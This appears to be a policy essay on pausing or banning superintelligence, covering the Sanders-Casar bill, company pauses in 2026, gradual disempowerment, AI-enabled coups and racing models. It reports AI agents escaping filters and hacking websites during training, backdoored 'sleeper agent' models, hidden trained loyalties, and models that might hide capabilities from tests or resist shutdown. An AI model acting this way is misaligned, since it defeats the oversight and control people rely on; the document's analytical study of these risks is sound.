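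In 2026 people in the AI industry began talking about "pacing". *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can find problems, but they don't slow development. The other two steps could, but no company can take them alone. Rivals who agree to hold back their products may also break American antitrust law unless the government permits it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

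Slowing the growth of training runs can also delay AI progress less than expected. Suppose the largest training runs would otherwise grow fourfold each year, and developers agree to let them only double. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of twelvefold. A hundredfold gain would then take 2.6 years instead of 1.9, a delay of less than nine months. An agreement that restricted only the size of training runs would therefore have to be very strict to make much difference.

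### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their work. OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Press Trust of India attributed OpenAI's September pause to an agent that got past an internet filter during training. The Associated Press linked the same pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

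| Company | What happened first | What the company stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | The same attack | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its models broke into real organisations during tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
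| OpenAI | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until 1 October |

These cases show that a company can stop expensive work at short notice, at least for a few weeks, although people often said before 2026 that no company could afford to. The cases are much weaker evidence that companies would stop for long enough to prevent a catastrophe. Each pause applied to one company, and OpenAI promised to keep its September pause in place only until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

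### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. Both parts apply whether or not anyone intends harm, so the bill is fully survival-oriented.

The ban would cover developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing artificial superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide. A system would count as superintelligence if it exceeded human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes overthrowing the federal government in the second test. A model that could help a company's leaders seize power would therefore be illegal even if it obeyed them perfectly.

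The first test became narrower before the bill reached Congress. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, an AI as good as an ordinary employee at most office work might have been illegal. In the version introduced on 23 September, a system meets the test only if it is better than humans.

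The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar described the provision as a ban, but Stan, drawing on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because experimenters have already got current models to deceive people, so a strict ban on systems that can deceive might cover models now on sale.

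Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced models without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This is one of the more useful parts of the bill, since this process could begin inside a company. But developers already use models to write code and run experiments, so the department would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

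The pause on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations would begin at once. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Models already on the market could stay there. Read literally, though, the rule against fine-tuning would stop developers from repairing a dangerous flaw in a released model, and would stop safety researchers from testing better training methods on the models that matter most. An exception for supervised repairs and safety research would fix this, but officials would have to make sure that developers didn't use it to make models more capable.

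A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers, would write the permanent rules. Its secretary would adjust the compute threshold every year, which partly addresses the problem of improving algorithms. Companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and would need the department's final approval before releasing it publicly. The department could monitor systems at every stage, including before release, and could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. These powers would cover much of the internal use that the state laws and earlier federal bills leave to the developer.

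The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This is the least convincing clause in the bill. As Barnett notes, ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips, so officials couldn't be sure they had destroyed them all. A system able to disempower humanity might also resist destruction. The ban can protect people only if officials act before anyone builds such a system.

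The penalties are far harsher than the fines in state law. Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could lose the right to work in the AI industry for 10 years. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, along with the intellectual property and assets involved in the violation. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Prison terms could deter even a very rich company, because its executives can't pass them on to shareholders. They could also discourage employees from reporting violations they took part in, so the law would work better if it protected people who come forward.

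### The bill's prospects

Sanders introduced the Senate bill on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House bill the next day. Both bills went to committee. If they are still there when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will then control both chambers. Sanders and Casar said before the election that the bill should be a top priority if that happened, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original supporters, wants a pause and a ban on the agenda from "day 1". However, most Senate bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a president's veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", using the word as a new name for AI in general. The remark is therefore weak evidence of his view of the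 systems the bill would ban, but he also promised not to rein in the industry. The bill is unlikely to become law before his term ends in January 2029 unless he changes his mind or a serious accident changes the politics.

Some people in the AI industry support the ban. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely result of current AI development is an existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, shares their worry and praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but he called for "a more measured approach".

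Polls suggest that many Americans support a pause or ban. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so the survey's wording calls for some caution. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities gave people arguments for and against a pause, and about half supported one while a quarter opposed it. Neither survey asked whether people would still want a halt if it meant higher prices, fewer jobs or a Chinese lead.

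Voters' decisions in November 2026 are even harder to interpret. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them. The main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so people who voted for restrictions may have no opinion about superintelligence.

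Campaigners are trying to pass similar laws elsewhere. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries. One speaker supporting a British ban argued that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". This contradicts a common argument for racing, since many governments assume that building the most powerful AI at home will make them more sovereign.

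### Defining a system that does not exist

A ban on superintelligence has to define something nobody has seen. If the definition refers to "human cognitive performance", that could mean the performance of an average person, an expert in each field or a whole research laboratory. Models already do better than the average person on many written tests, but still make mistakes that a child wouldn't. Counting the domains in which a system outperforms humans is no easier, because the answer depends on whether chemistry counts as one domain or fifty.

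The bill's second test, whether a system can destroy or disempower humanity, is closer to what the ban is meant to prevent. But nobody can run that test safely, so officials would have to infer the answer from smaller abilities, such as whether the system can copy itself or get round security. A model that recognised the tests could hide what it can do.

Supporters can reply that a law could state a ban on superintelligence as its aim and enforce it through measurable limits set well below that level, such as a compute threshold and a list of precursor abilities. These limits would also stop some harmless systems, and supporters of the ban have to accept that. A weaker reply is that law often manages with vague categories, as when courts decide what counts as reckless driving without a complete list of reckless acts. That works because drivers can see roughly where the line is and courts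 can correct mistakes, whereas a mistake about superintelligence might be permanent.

### The jump when a pause ends

During a pause, factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms. When the pause ends, developers may make up for lost time all at once. Suppose that each year the stock of chips doubles and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three. After a two-year pause, the largest possible training run would be (2 × 3)² = 36 times as effective as before.

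Without the pause, capability would have grown just as much over those two years, but in several smaller steps. Testers could have studied each generation and fixed some of its faults before the next. Under the same assumptions, a six-month pause would lead to a jump of only about 2.4 times, so this objection is stronger against long pauses than against the one proposed in the 2023 letter.

A government could avoid much of the jump by lifting the limit gradually. If the permitted effective size of training runs tripled every six months, a 36-fold gain would be spread over about 20 months. The government would have to keep enforcing a limit after announcing that the danger was lower, while companies with idle data centres pressed it to lift the limit faster.

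The length of a pause also affects what companies do during it. A company that expects to resume in six months will keep buying chips, while one that expects to wait ten years probably won't. For each year of waiting, a halt with no end date may therefore lead to a smaller jump when development resumes than a short pause with a fixed date would, though the halt would also cost more.

### What people lose by waiting

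If more capable AI could cure diseases, every year of delay means that some people die who would have lived. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. Suppose advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, or 600,000 a year. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would save more lives than it cost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than

600,000 ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075%.

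If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.375 percentage points to be worthwhile. Even someone very optimistic about AI medicine should therefore accept a delay that makes extinction slightly less likely. But this argument holds only if people use the delay to make AI safer.

Much of the benefit may also be available without new frontier models. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from AI. Hospitals and drug companies have barely begun to use what current models can do. A system built to predict how a drug behaves can use far less compute than a general-purpose frontier model. A total ban on AI would be much harder to justify than a ban on the most capable general systems.

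### Stopping alone

Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. MIRI favours a halt but estimates that one country stopping alone would gain only about six months. After that, developers elsewhere could build what that country had refused to build, and they might take less care. Barnett also warns that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals.

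An American pause could still do more than a pause elsewhere. Most AI chips are in American data centres, and foreign companies that distil American models would have no stronger ones to learn from. Six months might also be enough to start negotiations, and a government asking others to stop is more believable if it has stopped too. These are good reasons for a short pause during talks, but not for a long one if the talks fail.

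A legislature could write the law so that the pause begins only when other leading countries have adopted an equivalent limit. This removes most of the risk of stopping alone but lets any one of those countries block the pause by doing nothing. The Sanders-Casar bill would instead start the pause first and require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad.

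### Who decides when to resume

The bill would end its pause when the department was fully staffed and had issued its rules. Officials could check these conditions fairly easily, but they don't measure safety. A president who opposed the law could appoint a like-minded secretary, hire staff quickly and approve weak rules, and the pause would end without anyone being better able to control AI.

The pause could also last years longer than lawmakers intended. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010 and it opened a year later, but senators who disliked it refused to confirm a director until July 2013. Opponents of AI could use the same tactic to keep the new department understaffed and prolong the pause. A fixed deadline for ending the pause would prevent that, but it would also encourage companies to wait for the deadline instead of helping to write good rules.

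The conditions in the October 2025 statement are more relevant but much harder to check. If scientific consensus means nearly everyone agrees, a small group of dissenters can keep the prohibition in force forever. If a bare majority is enough, companies could influence the result by hiring and funding scientists who share their view. Requiring public support prevents such a large decision from being made without the public's consent, but public support is not evidence that a system is safe.

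A workable plan for lifting limits on AI development would need both evidence and a decision. An independent panel could report on whether developers can reliably detect deception, contain a model that tries to escape and predict what a larger training run will produce. Elected officials could then decide whether the remaining risk was worth taking. The panel should include people from outside both the companies and the campaigns for a ban, since both groups have strong reasons to want a particular answer. Panel members would still be judging systems nobody has built, which is a good reason to lift any limit in small steps and keep the power to restore it.

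### Losing the ability to stop

A government that isn't ready to stop AI now may want to be able to later. Barnett's *The Closing Window*, from August 2026, asks what could take that option away. He identifies fifteen developments and grades how easily governments could reverse each one:

| How hard it is to reverse | Development |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving |
| Almost impossible | A new method, or running models for longer, makes limits on training ineffective |
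| Almost impossible | Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Almost impossible | The weights of such a model get out |
| Almost impossible | A model that can survive without human help gets loose |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of new chip production |
| Difficult | Developers learn to split large training runs among small clusters |
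| Difficult | Restrictions on research fail |
| Difficult | Society comes to depend on AI, or the public strongly supports more of it |
| Difficult | More countries become important in AI, or the great powers go to war |
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
| Reversible | AI companies gain political influence |
| Reversible | States refuse international inspection |
| Reversible | Governments are unwilling to deter or punish violations |

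Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause enormous harm, if it could substantially help build another model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model that is very good at AI research would count even if it never harmed anyone directly. He worries particularly about this kind because the danger is less obvious and the commercial reasons to build it are strong. Once such a model exists, people could use it to improve algorithms without another large training run.

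Several of the other developments can lead to such a model, and once it is trained, each further step is harder to undo. If only the developer has the weights, governments can at least monitor that developer's computers. If the weights leak, thousands of people might run the model on clusters too small to monitor. If the model can acquire its own computing power and resist shutdown, only desperate options remain. Barnett cites a RAND study that considers shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. Even these might fail, since some data centres have shielding.

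The four developments that Barnett calls reversible are mostly political. A new government can accept inspections that its predecessor refused, and voters can turn against an industry they used to admire. But algorithms keep improving while politicians argue, so even a reversible political delay can have permanent effects. Dependence on AI makes the delay more likely, because the losses from stopping become more visible as hospitals, armies and investors come to rely on continued progress.

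There is no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. Taken alone, that argument could justify almost any restriction, because a government can always imagine that the point of no return is just ahead. The argument is more persuasive for measures that impose little burden, and most of Barnett's recommendations are among the less burdensome ones. He wants governments to find out where chips are and to have new chips built with location checks that nobody can switch off. He also wants export controls that keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. Companies would report their models' dangerous abilities, and inspectors might work permanently inside AI companies, as they do at American nuclear plants.

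Some of these measures have greater drawbacks than others. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers and having them rent computing power instead. Universities and start-ups would then depend on a few large cloud companies, some of which also compete with them in AI. A government that can see who uses every large cluster could abuse that information, so the law should restrict what officials may do with it.

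An off switch for AI development appeals to people who disagree about AI because it lets them postpone the argument. Those who expect AI to remain manageable can see it as insurance, while those who expect a catastrophe can see it as preparation for a halt. But the switch becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms let smaller and smaller clusters train a dangerous model. Governments would have to keep extending their monitoring to those clusters or use the switch before it stopped working.

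## Rules against a gradual loss of human influence

A government could still be able to shut down AI systems but not dare to, because hospitals, banks and the army would stop working too. This would be the passive loss of control described earlier, which can happen without a hostile user or a faulty model. The danger comes from the combined effect of millions of decisions to use AI in place of people, so regulators would miss it if they only checked customers and tested models individually.

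*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account of this danger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classes it as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. Much of the protection would therefore have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

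### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep institutions roughly in line with their wishes in two ways. One is by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is by providing the labour, taxes and cooperation that institutions can't work without, which gives institutions a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

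For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers, and household spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies mostly pay people to produce what other people want. If AI became better and cheaper at nearly all work, wages would fall, and people would have less power as customers. Competition would push even reluctant companies to replace workers with AI. There might be little warning, because in a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks.

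The state depends on people too. A government funded by taxes on workers needs them to be productive, but one funded by taxes on AI companies could neglect them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Elections could continue but gradually come to change very little as AI systems draft the laws and advise the politicians.

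Culture has a similar safeguard, because ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems write and pass on much of what people read, a harmful belief could survive without healthy human believers. A small example is "Sydney", a hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

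Each change makes the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Even the remedies can reduce people's influence. If the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, it gains power over them just when it needs them less.

A gradual loss of influence need not look like a disaster. If the economy grew tenfold while the share that people direct fell from all of it to a fifth, people would be twice as rich but would decide little about the future. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. By that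 definition, handing many decisions to AI is not itself a catastrophe, and the law should above all protect people's ability to take those decisions back.

### Whether owners, voters and aligned AI would prevent it

One of the more detailed replies is a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. The notes accept that wages may disappear but point out that people would still own the companies and could have AI invest for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. Economic power would then end up with a small group of human owners. The notes estimate that everyone losing power after developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

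This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it is little comfort to most people. The poorer half of American households own about 1% of the country's shares. Ownership also lasts only as long as a state enforces it, and someone who lives entirely on investments has nothing to fall back on if she loses them, whereas a worker can earn more. An owner can also become a figurehead, like the British king, who has no say in how the government spends the taxes collected in his name. The comparison is imperfect, though, because English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, not through a gradual change that people might not notice.

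Voters could also set the rules. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) offers a mathematical reply, in which institutions are enough to protect people only while

AI's dependence on people + the cost of conflict to AI > the share that people need.

As AI systems stop needing human work, the first term falls to zero and the outcome depends entirely on the second. The paper concedes that laws would still protect people if they continued to bind AI after that point, so the dispute is about whether such laws are possible. The model also treats AI as a party that wants resources for itself, so it is much less informative about systems that want only what their owners want.

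Well-aligned AI could warn people and represent their interests. According to the Alignment Forum notes, the heads of a few governments and companies would get honest advice about where competition was leading and would have strong reason to agree to stop it. But a ministry's AI might serve the ministry rather than any person in it, and leaders often ignore good advice. The notes also consider a future in which customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling honest AI and nobody hears the warning. They describe this scenario as more convincing than expected, but still not very likely.

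Another objection is that people would have time to react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse and for showing a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The American votes against data centres in November 2026 support this objection. However, resistance gets harder with time, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and this is a reason to protect people's influence while they still have plenty of it.

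Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a related warning that November, writing that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. He added that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He did not say whether Meta is on that path, as The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out. He mentioned Mark Zuckerberg's call for AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to build self-improving AI. Doing so might delay superintelligence, but it would do nothing about gradual disempowerment, which happens through ordinary commercial use.

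Representative Ansari responded by repeating her call for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These measures would help against gradual disempowerment only if the models that remained legal were too weak to replace most workers.

### A small group taking power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster way for people to lose influence in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a country needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. During the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, the KGB's Alpha Group refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials might obey such orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether military AI could ever allow for this kind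 of disobedience, which, according to the paper, helped to prevent nuclear war.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make a coup easier. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone could secretly train a loyalty into systems that others, including the army, then use. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

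A coup by a company's leaders counts as hostile use, but officials would struggle to identify it in time. The plotters would be authorised users and the models would follow their instructions, so neither access controls nor tests for malfunctions would detect the plot. Many of the steps could be legal. A president may automate a ministry to save money, and a chief executive may take personal charge of a company's internal models, without planning a coup. Power could become just as concentrated without a plot if owners let the market remove everyone else's bargaining power. A useful law would therefore limit how much control one person can have over powerful AI, without requiring proof of what that person intends.

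### Decisions reserved to humans

Some laws already require a person to decide. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as consent. In California, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse insurance cover for treatment as medically unnecessary. The EU's AI Act will require human overseers who can override high-risk systems, once that part of the law applies. In its defence law for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in launching nuclear weapons.

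A person assigned to review a computer's suggestions may simply approve them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The same year, the EU's highest court addressed part of this problem by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

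Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be stopgaps. The more money a company loses by keeping people involved, the harder it will look for a way around the rule, and a country that keeps people involved may fall behind one that doesn't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country should insist on human control of its rivals' military forces, since fully autonomous forces would be more dangerous. The United States and China have already endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

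### AI systems as owners and managers

A law can also stop AI systems from owning property or running companies. Since 2024, Utah has forbidden its public bodies to recognise AI as a legal person. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every company director to be human. A 2025 bill in Ohio would ban AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers.

There may be a way around such rules. Law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up an American limited liability company whose founding agreement binds it to follow a computer program, then leave the company with no human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would allow this.

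*How to Count AIs* instead proposes a legal form for AI agents, the "A-corp", partly to settle who is liable for what they do. It accepts that AI might come to control much of the economy this way, but argues that AI will be economically important whatever the law is. That is true, but a company that owns assets and lobbies politicians can gain influence in ways that a tool cannot. The Alignment Forum notes are comfortable with handing work to AI, but would still call for a human to own such a company until there was strong evidence that its AI was deeply aligned. Human ownership is a weak safeguard by itself, since an owner can collect the profits and never look at what the company does.

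### Hidden loyalties and shared control

Outsiders can check a model for improper loyalties only if they know what its developer told it to do. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. It then began publishing its prompts. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office the system prompt and a description of the principles the model should follow. But this duty might not cover a version that a developer makes for its own leaders and never sells.

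A loyalty trained into a model's weights would not appear in any prompt. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws if it gave 2024, and later safety training did not remove this behavior. Auditors have had some success in finding hidden aims. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, three of four teams found one that colleagues had trained into a model. The fourth team had no access to the weights or the training data. A law on loyalty audits should therefore guarantee auditors that access.

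Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want several independent groups to share access to the strongest systems, so that no leader has capabilities that nobody else can match. No law seems to require this yet. Sharing access also conflicts with the rules against hostile use, which limit dangerous capabilities to as few people as possible. Each extra organisation with access gives thieves another target, but if only one organisation has access, no other can resist it. A compromise would be to keep the weights in one secure place while requiring people from separate institutions to approve sensitive uses and read the logs.

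### Spreading the income

If wages disappear, people will need some other claim on what the economy produces. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and argues that governments should introduce the tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. It cites oil states as evidence, but wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway is a better example for the argument about timing, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

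Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from an investment fund built on oil revenue since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and a year later the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature must approve the dividend each year like other spending. Most Alaskans have other income, but people without wages would be in a much weaker position. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people living on a basic income might feel forced to become full-time activists, because lobbying for a bigger payment would be their only way to get ahead.

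The Alignment Forum notes suggest giving people assets instead. The state would tax AI, give everyone a share of the revenue to invest, and let them spend only the returns. A government would find it harder to confiscate millions of private accounts than to reduce next year's payment. Still, nobody knows whether people who own assets but do no necessary work can keep their political influence for generations.

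### Measuring human influence

Officials need to know whether these rules work, and most of the measurements don't exist yet.

| Instrument | What officials could measure | What nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reserved to humans | How many deliberately planted errors the human reviewers catch | Whether reviewers stay alert when the AI is nearly always right |
| Limits on AI ownership | The assets of companies that no person directs | How many such companies exist |
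| Loyalty audits | How often auditors find a loyalty that testers have planted | Whether they would find one that a skilled insider had hidden |
| Shared control | How many independent people must approve a sensitive use | Whether the added protection against a coup outweighs the added risk of theft |
| Broad distribution of income | How much income households would keep if the government stopped paying them | Whether income without work preserves political power |

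Kulveit and colleagues also suggest society-wide indicators, including AI's share of national output, the share of major business decisions that AI systems make, and how much of what people read and watch comes from human authors. They would also track how complicated laws become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. Some of these indicators are ambiguous. Laws, for example, were hard to read long before AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) starts from what people want to keep control of, which might produce a shorter and more useful list.

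Human influence could shrink greatly without any single year looking alarming. If the share of important decisions that people make fell by 2% each year, only about 36% of the original share would remain after fifty years (0.98⁵⁰). Nobody has shown at what level people would lose the power to reverse the trend, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Governments can still start measuring human influence now, and they have reason to hurry because they can only recognise a decline if they have figures from before it began.

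## Why states race and what they have agreed so far

A national rule on AI may not protect the country that adopts it. The rule governs what happens inside that country, but AI systems developed abroad can still do harm there. OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government portal, among other websites, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Australia's government had no say in how the company trained or tested the agents.

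A strict law can also drive projects abroad. President Trump said in November 2026 that he would not let American companies build data centres in other countries, though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) does not explain how. Few governments, however, have enough power over the industry to do this. Developers elsewhere can also catch up, which MIRI thinks would take only about six months.

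Suppose a country's developers create a tenth of the world's danger. Stopping them would remove at most a tenth of the danger to the country's own people, but the country would bear all the resulting losses. If it has 1% of the world's population, 99% of the people it protects live elsewhere. So even a government that takes the risk seriously has reason to do less than humanity as a whole would want. Some defences against hostile use have less of this problem, since a country that repairs its hospitals' networks protects those hospitals whatever other countries do.

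### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

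A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

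*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If the result is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams and *e* and *μ* both equal to 1, *s* is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected value is then 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if both took every precaution. Neither team can reach 0.5 alone, because becoming more careful mainly raises the other team's chance of winning.

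Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
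| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Disaster is less likely when teams are less hostile to each other and, in most cases, when there are fewer of them. It is also less likely when success depends more on skill, because teams then gain less by taking risks. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions, and so does a team that knows it is weak. This complicates arms control, because inspectors who reassure each side that the other is obeying the rules may also reveal how close the race is.

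The percentages depend on the model's simple assumptions and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every team always races, so it leaves out the choice that matters most for a treaty, which is whether to race at all.

### Two states that can race or hold back

A smaller example includes that choice. Each of two states can race to build superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 10 to a state, losing is worth 0, and if both hold back, each gets 4. If either state races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe worth −100 to both. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each wins half the time. A state can then expect:

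- 4 if both hold back
- 5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 5 − 105*p* if both race
- 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p* if it races alone
- −100*p* if it holds back while the other races

| | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 3% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 4.5 | 1.9 | −5.5 |
| It races alone | 9.5 | 6.7 | −1 |
| It holds back alone | −0.5 | −3 | −10 |

If the risk is below about 1%, both states prefer a race to mutual restraint, so they have nothing to negotiate.

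From about 1% to 5.5%, both states would be better off if both held back, but both race anyway. At 3%, each gets 4 if both hold back and 1.9 if both race. But a state can get 6.7 by racing while its rival holds back, and if its rival races, it does better by racing too. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is not enough here because each side would gain by breaking it.

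Above about 5.5%, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, so neither state wants to cheat a partner that keeps its word. But holding back alone is still worse than racing, so each state holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, restraint is the better choice when

*q* > (5 − 5*p*) ÷ (105*p* − 1).

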